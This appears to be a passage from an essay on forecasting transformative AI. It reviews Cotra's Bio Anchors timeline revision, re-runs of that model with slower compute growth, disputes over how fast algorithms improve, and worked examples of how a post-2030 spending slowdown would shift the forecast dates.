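He has also conceded that the data centres would probably cost more than his scenarios say. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute in 2024. If a single run takes only about 5% of a developer's compute budget, the developer has to pay for far more computing power than the run uses.

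### Cotra's revision

Cotra shortened her timeline before most of these measurements existed. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), she moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered the bar. She had pictured a model able to do nearly all remote work, especially scientific research, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough. For example, an AI scientist that would otherwise take ten years to build would take only one if automated AI research made progress ten times faster.

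She also came to think that the first transformative models might not need to learn new skills efficiently, because a model trained on short tasks might be able to speed up AI research by writing code. That need had been her main argument for long training horizons, so she gave more weight to an anchor based on scaling language models up to about the size of a brain.

Two of Cotra's changes concerned the supply of compute. She had underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. By my calculation, correcting this makes the date about two and a half years earlier at the original forecast's growth rate. She also thought that profitable AI would attract more investment in chips and algorithms than past trends implied.

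One reason for a later date was the Chinchilla result, which meant that a model of a given size needs more data than she had assumed. But she found the reasons for an earlier date much stronger overall.

### The same model with slower growth

Another re-run of Cotra's model uses much slower growth. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, and 89 experts on existential risk. Both groups forecast the price of computation, spending on the largest training run and the efficiency of an image classifier, among other things. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, put the superforecasters' median answers into the model.

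With slower growth, the probability of transformative AI was 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Cotra's own inputs gave about 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Slower growth therefore lowered the 2100 figure by 18 percentage points and moved much of the remaining probability later, with 25 of the 60 points falling between 2070 and 2100.

Some of the tournament's forecasts were already wrong by 2023, as Hadshar points out, so the result is a poor guide to the actual date but more useful as a test of the model. Even with pessimistic inputs, most of the model's probability for 2100 remains as long as compute keeps growing for decades.

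### How fast algorithms really improve

The threefold rate of algorithmic progress matters most in these re-runs and is the hardest to measure. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a formula to the size, training data and error of models from different years. The paper attributes any improvement over time to better algorithms if size and data don't explain it.

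*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out a weakness in this method. Developers choose how much data to use partly according to how good their algorithms are. A developer with excellent algorithms might lead the market with a modest amount of data and see no reason to collect more. A formula fitted to models from such developers would understate the value of data and overstate the contribution of algorithms.

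This error could be large. In the Chinchilla formula, the exponent β describes how quickly a model's error falls as data grows. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, but the comparison of published models gave about 0.04. The method divides by β to calculate the rate of progress, so a first estimate is that the rate is about nine times too high. Because the division applies to the logarithm of growth, correcting for this would turn threefold growth into about 1.13-fold.

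Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because the developers with the most data may have the best algorithms. In a simulation with a true rate of 45% a year, the method gave 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithms was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

Whitfill and two colleagues later used a different method, and their result supports the faster rate. They measured how much extra compute helps within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and attributed the rest of the improvement in AI systems over time to algorithms. They estimated a rate of about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold (converted from their growth rates).

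*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) more directly looks for models that match an earlier model's abilities with less compute. It had too few suitable models to test whether the rate of this efficiency gain depends on the size of the training run.

Better data may account for part of the apparent progress in algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* couldn't separate the effect of better data from the effect of using the same data better. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says models become three times cheaper to develop each year because of both new techniques and better data. A shortage of good text could therefore slow the progress that timeline models attribute to algorithms.

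### Why the date may be soon or much later

Much of the measured growth comes from rising spending. Spending on hardware has grown 1.7-fold a year and training runs have become longer, so the cost of the largest run has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Crox calculates that this growth can last only until about 2030. By then, each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars to build data centres for training and about as much again to serve customers, a total approaching $1 trillion. He thinks companies are unlikely to spend that much unless their systems already seem very close to human-level AI.

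This leads to the argument that transformative AI will arrive either by about 2030 or much later. If fast growth doesn't provide enough compute by about 2030, getting the rest will take far longer because spending can no longer multiply every year. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute increases by about five orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2030, a gain that would take 16 years at 2.1-fold a year.

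Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) makes a similar calculation. If the length of tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every 170 days, AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. Growth in compute will probably start to slow around then.

Cotra's 2022 probabilities have roughly this shape too, rising by almost four percentage points a year in the late 2030s but only one point a year in the 2040s. One reader objected that nobody can be confident enough about when growth will level off to justify such a sharp slowdown.

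The argument is right that the chance of success in any one year should fall when growth slows, but "much later" may be too strong, because price-performance and algorithms can keep improving after spending levels off. Developers could also keep their largest training runs growing for some years by using a bigger share of their chips for them.

### Whether algorithms need more compute too

How much a slowdown matters depends on whether algorithms can keep improving without rapid growth in compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the testing organisation METR, predicts that limits on compute will slow progress somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms will make up for part of the loss. It measures progress by an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes half the time. This horizon doubled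 about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that slower growth in compute would slow algorithms as well. Their argument has three steps:

1. An AI's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and so on both training compute and algorithms.
2. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. As good ideas become harder to find, steady progress requires ever more experiments.
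3. If developers divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed shares, both grow at the same rate as the total.

Together with the steady growth of compute and time horizons up to 2025, this implies:

**growth in time horizon = c × growth in compute**

Growth here means doublings per year, and c is a constant. At OpenAI, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so c is close to 1. If compute doubled every 14 months instead of every seven, the time horizon would also double about every 14 months.

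Whitfill and colleagues applied this formula to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them must come after the slowdown begins.

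The evidence for the formula is limited and comes from only two model families, Llama and Qwen. Within each family, every tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor, but the gains levelled off slightly in the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven.

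Their biggest assumption is that compute, not researchers' time, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do so much research that algorithms improve ever faster without more hardware. Adding human researchers to the formula makes little difference. If compute growth halves while the number of researchers keeps growing as before, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Automated researchers, which Davidson's model includes, could make a much larger difference.

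Some algorithmic improvements can also depend on compute because they work better in larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Some of what researchers measured as better algorithms was therefore a result of training larger models. If training runs stop growing, improvements like this one stop becoming more valuable. The paper found no such effect when it compared two versions of the transformer or two common training methods.

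Time horizons have already departed from the steady trend that Whitfill and colleagues rely on. Astral Codex Ten notes that time horizons began growing faster around 2024, when developers started letting models use more compute to answer each question. A new way to use compute can therefore speed up progress even if training compute doesn't grow faster, and another new method might partly offset a slowdown in that growth.

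The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an automated coder, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its member Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new METR data. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in August. If these medians are right, AI will take over most programming before spending levels off, and the faster research that results might keep algorithms improving afterwards.

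### A slowdown worked through

An example shows how much depends on growth after 2030. Suppose transformative AI needs ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest run of 2025. At 10.7-fold a year, each year adds 1.03 orders of magnitude:

- 10 ÷ 1.03 = 9.7 years, so the date is about 2035

Now suppose that spending stops growing in 2030. If price-performance still improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 1.5-fold, effective compute grows 2.1-fold a year, or 0.322 orders of magnitude:

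- 5 years × 1.03 = 5.15 orders of magnitude by 2030
- 10 − 5.15 = 4.85 still to go
- 4.85 ÷ 0.322 = 15 years, so the date is about 2045

If chips and algorithms almost stop improving too, and growth falls to 1.1-fold, each year adds only 0.0414 orders of magnitude:

- 4.85 ÷ 0.0414 = 117 years, so the date is about 2147

Ten orders of magnitude is demanding by the standards of Bio Anchors. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP was equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The next table applies the same three growth rates to the anchors, starting from that figure.

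| Anchor | Orders of magnitude beyond 2025 | 10.7-fold throughout | 2.1-fold from 2030 | 1.1-fold from 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon (1e32 FLOP) | 2.9 | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon (3e34) | 5.4 | 2030 | 2031 | 2036 |
| Long horizon (1e38) | 8.9 | 2034 | 2042 | 2121 |
| Evolution (1e41) | 11.9 | 2037 | 2051 | after 2190 |

The lifetime anchor, at 1e28 FLOP, is missing because the largest training runs of 2025 had already passed it. Those runs didn't produce transformative AI, so a full re-run of the model should move some probability from low compute requirements to higher ones.

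At the measured growth rate, training compute reaches the medium-horizon anchor around 2030, too soon for a slowdown to delay it much. A slowdown has a much larger effect on the long-horizon and evolution anchors, which together have 25% of the weight in Cotra's forecast. If growth slows to 2.1-fold a year, compute reaches them 8 to 14 years later, and if it slows to 1.1-fold, compute reaches neither until after 2100.

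These dates assume that algorithms can keep improving without limit. If algorithmic progress is capped at a thousandfold, as Cotra assumes for the medium-horizon anchor, physical compute would have to grow to 3e31 FLOP. It would reach that level in about 2034 at the measured growth rate of 3.6-fold a year. If growth in physical compute falls to 1.4-fold a year in 2030, the date moves to about 2044, and if it falls to 1.1-fold, to about 2078. A slowdown in chips and spending therefore causes a much longer delay if algorithms are close to their limit.

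The starting point for measuring algorithmic progress is also uncertain. *Open Thread 422*, on Astral Codex Ten, highlights a comment by David Schneider-Joseph about how Cotra estimated the gap between 2020 algorithms and the brain. Her comparisons included dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He points out that most of them would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. If so, the comparisons provide little evidence about 2020 in particular, and counting algorithmic gains from that year could make the forecast dates too early or too late.

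Since nobody knows the requirement, a forecast has to spread its probability over many possible values. For a simple example, suppose the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and 20 orders of magnitude beyond 2025. The probability of reaching it by a given year is then the number of orders of magnitude gained by that year, divided by 20:

| Growth after 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Added after 2050 |
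|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold a year | 26% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 2.1-fold | 26% | 58% | 100% | 42 points |
| 1.1-fold | 26% | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% | 0 points |

A moderate slowdown adds the most probability between 2050 and 2100, because it leaves many requirements that AI developers haven't met by 2050 but can meet by 2100. Those decades add little probability if growth is very fast, because developers have already met every requirement in the range by 2050, or if there is almost no growth, because they never meet most of them.

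If no transformative AI exists in 2050, Bio Anchors implies a 58% chance of it by 2100. In this example, the chance is 100% if growth is 2.1-fold a year and about 15% if it is 1.1-fold. The 100% figure depends on the assumption that no requirement exceeds 20 orders of magnitude, and a wider range would lower both of the example's figures.
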